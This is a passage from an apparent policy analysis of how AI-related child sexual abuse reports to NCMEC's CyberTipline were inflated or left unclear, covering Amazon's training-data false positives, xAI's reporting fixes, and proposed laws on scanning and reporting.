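The main reason CyberTipline reports can miss this abuse is that no provider can monitor the image generators that people run on their own computers. The results come to light only if the users share them or police seize the machine. IWF says that offenders often use images of real victims to train AI models, which suggests that many have models under their own control. It has also found subscription sites where customers can generate abuse images from a choice of AI models of children, some clearly based on known victims. The people who run such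 sites are very unlikely to report their customers to NCMEC.

An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the share of offences missed changes. If companies and analysts miss nine offences in ten every year, the number they find will still rise in line with the true number. As OpenAI and xAI get better at catching users, their reports will overstate the growth in abuse. But if those users then switch to private models, reports could level off or even fall while the abuse continues to increase.

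## What lawmakers, NCMEC and companies did about it

Almost everyone involved wants clearer reports. They disagree about whether NCMEC or the companies should make them clearer, whether that requires a new law, and how carefully AI developers should check suspected CSAM in training data before reporting it.

### Who should fix unclear reports

Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for much of the confusion, but her main demand in January was that NCMEC change its form. Companies tick the single "Generative AI" box for very different reasons, so she wants separate options for the different roles AI can play. She argues that these could have prevented months of misunderstanding.

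NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting systems, which would take several years and allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that the quality of reports would still depend on the information companies chose to enter.

In Amazon's case, Pfefferkorn has the better argument. Amazon knew these files came from training data, so its software could easily have ticked a "training data" box on every report. NCMEC and the public would then have known that the reports did not concern AI-generated images. NCMEC would still have needed the files or their hashes to find the false positives, and Pfefferkorn points out that the form has no specific field for the kind of hash that matches similar pictures.

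NCMEC's reply applies better to the other 200,000 or so reports, in which AI's role is unknown. Companies could already have explained that role in the free-text field. More options would make this easier, but NCMEC can't require companies to use them, because the law lets companies decide what to include in a report.

NCMEC's own software can also misroute reports. Meta (2026) told Senator Grassley that in September 2025 it began to label some lower-priority sexual conversations separately, so that NCMEC would not send them directly to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. In January 2026, Meta found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. By Meta's account, fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. Meta was defending itself against NCMEC's criticism, and the example does not involve AI, but it suggests that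 better labels will help only if NCMEC's software handles them correctly.

In June 2026, Senator Ossoff of Georgia, a co-sponsor of the REPORT Act, asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" (Ossoff, 2026). He also requested figures for each year from 2023 to early 2026, with separate counts for chatbot conversations and for AI-generated CSAM, including images from "nudifying" apps, which make a clothed person look naked. Those figures could show which kinds of AI-related reports grew, which published data does not. Ossoff asked for an answer by 22 July. NCMEC's page on generative AI still breaks down only the 2025 total by type of use.

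Childlight, a child-safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, made another proposal in its *Into the Light Index* (2026), published in November. According to EconoTimes, Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and material that combines real and synthetic elements. These would help police see when an image shows a real child who may need protection. Unlike Pfefferkorn's options, which would describe what someone did with AI, Childlight's categories describe images. They would not cover a refused prompt, a chat, or an ordinary photograph that Amazon's scanner wrongly flagged as CSAM.

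Childlight also warns that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM. Even so, it calculates that AI-related reports have risen by more than 8,400% since 2023. That percentage means little, because the form had no AI option until October 2023.

Google has begun to do more of the labelling itself, and in August it announced a system to identify and tag AI-generated CSAM (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*). If other companies do the same, police will get better information, but the count of AI-related reports will probably rise. Some files that companies now report without a label would be counted as AI-related, even if offenders made no more of them than before.

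### Whether companies need a new law

Grassley has tried to improve reports through public pressure. On 2 March, he asked NCMEC which companies it had regularly contacted about poor reporting, what those companies had changed, and which location data would help most. NCMEC answered on 16 March with complaints about eight companies: Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, Grindr, Roblox, xAI and Amazon AI Services. Together, the eight filed 81% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025.

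Grassley wrote to all eight companies in April. In his letter to xAI, Grassley (2026) asked how the company had responded to NCMEC's feedback and what it was doing to provide better location information. He gave it two weeks to reply. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate* (2026) reports that he released the companies' answers on 1 June. In August, NCMEC told him that all eight had worked with it to "significantly improve" their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

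Amazon's changes address both of NCMEC's complaints, the false positives and the missing detail. People now review matches from public web data before the company files a report. Its reports also include the file, the file name and the web address where Amazon found it.

xAI, whose reports NCMEC had at first found mostly unusable, now supplies names, email addresses and login addresses, and includes location information in most reports. It also includes the prompt when a report concerns image generation. That should make it easier for NCMEC to tell what part AI played, so the unexplained share of the 2026 reports may be smaller.

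The Senate Judiciary Committee credits Grassley's inquiry with these improvements, but xAI had made its main repair earlier. According to the committee's April release, NCMEC met xAI staff in 2025 and went to X Corp. when that did not solve the problem. xAI then resubmitted its past reports. Fernández (2026) says the company had done this for 28,255 users by 10 January, seven weeks before Grassley's first letter to NCMEC. If all of the roughly 135,000 reports xAI filed in 2025 concerned those users, it filed nearly five per user.

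The inquiry probably had more influence on Amazon. In its April answer, Amazon described new filters that "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but did not promise that people would check every match before filing. The committee first mentioned that change in August. But Bloomberg's investigation had embarrassed Amazon in January, so Grassley's letter was not the only pressure on the company.

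It is also unclear how much the reports have improved, since the committee's summary gives no figure for the share that police can now use. Companies that improve voluntarily can later get worse. In 2024, 35% of reports from Grindr, a dating app, contained some location information, but in 2025 only 4% did.

NCMEC vice president Staca Shehan told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that current law does not oblige companies to submit "timely, substantive, consistent information" (Shehan, 2026, *Testimony of Staca Shehan*). Shehan asked Congress to pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would strengthen reporting requirements, and stressed the need for details about the identity and location of child victims. Congress had not passed the bill when the End OSEAC Coalition, a group of nearly 40 organisations, urged members to do so later in 2026.

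Shehan cites the roughly twelvefold rise in companies' reports of child sex trafficking after the REPORT Act as evidence that legislation works. The rise is good evidence that a legal duty produces more reports, but not that it produces better ones. Meta says the same Act helped cause a surge in its reports of online enticement, which police then struggled to sort. Companies already report doubtful cases for fear of missing something, and a stricter law could make this worse if it penalised failures to report more heavily than useless reports.

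Requiring specific details would avoid some of that problem, but companies can supply only what they have. xAI knows who uses its chatbot, while Amazon can record the address of an image on a public website but doesn't know who put it there. A sensible rule would therefore require different details for training data than for users' accounts.

### What to require of training data

Amazon's scans were a safety measure. In April 2024, the company adopted the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse, voluntary commitments it made with the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles cover how AI models are developed, deployed and maintained. Amazon says it follows them by scanning training data for known CSAM and testing its models to reduce the risk that they will produce exploitative content. It also puts an invisible watermark on images from its own models.

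A developer that had never scanned its data would have filed none of these reports and avoided the scandal. Any new requirement should therefore not make it safer for companies to skip scanning.

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, is meant to encourage scanning of training data. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training data that developers or specialist data collectors gather with automated tools. NIST would have to work with other public and private bodies, including NCMEC, and allow the public to comment.

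The bill would protect companies that followed the framework from lawsuits over detecting, removing or reporting the material, unless they acted with intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence. This protection matters because scanning can leave a company handling illegal images. It may not extend to prosecution, because the bill protects against any "cause of action", a term that usually refers to civil claims. The bill would not change the existing duty to report.

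Senators Cornyn and Kim introduced the bill in July 2025. According to Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day and had not advanced further by June 2026.

The bill sets no accuracy standard and does not require human review, so NIST would have to decide how companies should handle doubtful matches. If the framework allowed companies to file every loose match automatically, the law would protect the practice that produced Amazon's million false reports.

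According to The Washington Times (2026), a missed case hurts victims, but false positives waste investigators' time. A company scanning training data can handle this trade-off in several ways.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, automatic filing | Catches more altered copies and needs few staff | Can flood the CyberTipline with false reports |
| Strict threshold, automatic filing | Produces fewer false reports | Misses more altered copies |
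| Loose threshold, human review before filing | Catches altered copies and removes most false matches | Takes time and exposes staff to disturbing images |

Human review looks feasible for a company of Amazon's size, even though its reviewers had to look at about 250 flagged files for each one they confirmed as CSAM. At 10 seconds per file, reviewing all 1,098,047 would take one person about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. At 30 seconds, it would take about four and a half years. Those times per file are guesses, and the estimate leaves out training, breaks and psychological support, but Amazon did complete the review by April. A small developer might find it much harder.

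Review also delays reports. A short delay should usually do little harm when the report concerns training data, because those scans look only for known images. Reports of users uploading new abuse images are more urgent, because the child may still be in danger.

It is probably best for a company to remove every loose match from its training data but report only the files that reviewers confirm. Amazon's current procedure seems close to this, although the company has not published its threshold or said whether its new filters also discard real CSAM.

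Even a correct report of a file in training data may not lead police to an offender. Its main use is to help get the image taken down. In 2025, NCMEC sent more than 170,000 notices about child sexual exploitation content to over 875 online platforms. According to Shehan, more than 45% of those platforms had not removed all the content within 12 days. Better reports from AI developers will do limited good if the sites hosting the images don't act on NCMEC's notices.

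### Which measures relied on the inflated figure

The PROACTIV bill had the closest connection to the misread figure, and the part of Senator Cornyn's announcement that relied on it is unfounded. The case for checking training data rests instead on the Stanford finding about LAION-5B, and Amazon's 4,376 confirmed files have since provided better evidence that web data contains child sexual abuse material.

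In his March letter, Grassley also used NCMEC's inflated count of 440,419 reports for the first half of 2025. He cited Bloomberg's article about Amazon's training data but did not mention that Amazon's reports made up most of that total. His inquiry does not depend on the count because it was about missing information, and Amazon's reports were an extreme example of that. The retractions also barely affect the scale of the problem he described, since removing the retracted reports lowers the eight companies' share of the 2025 total from 81% to about 80%.

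In that letter, Grassley presented the TAKE IT DOWN Act as part of the answer to the growth in AI cases. The Act required platforms to set up a process by May 2026 for victims to request the removal of sexual images, whether real or altered with AI. President Trump signed it in May 2025, two months before the first half-year figure became public, so Congress could not have relied on that figure.

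Supporters of the STOP CSAM Act mostly cite the CyberTipline's overall totals and the poor quality of many reports. Amazon's retracted reports are about 5% of the 2025 total, so removing them would hardly weaken the argument about scale. The retracted reports are also an example of the poor quality that supporters complain about.

The inflated number could do more damage in funding decisions. Pfefferkorn warned that it would distort judgments of what resources NCMEC needs. A budget based on 1.5 million AI-related reports would assume well over three times as many as NCMEC now counts. Even the lower count doesn't show how many analysts NCMEC needs, because a report with no file or user details may take little time, while one new image of an unknown child can require a long search.
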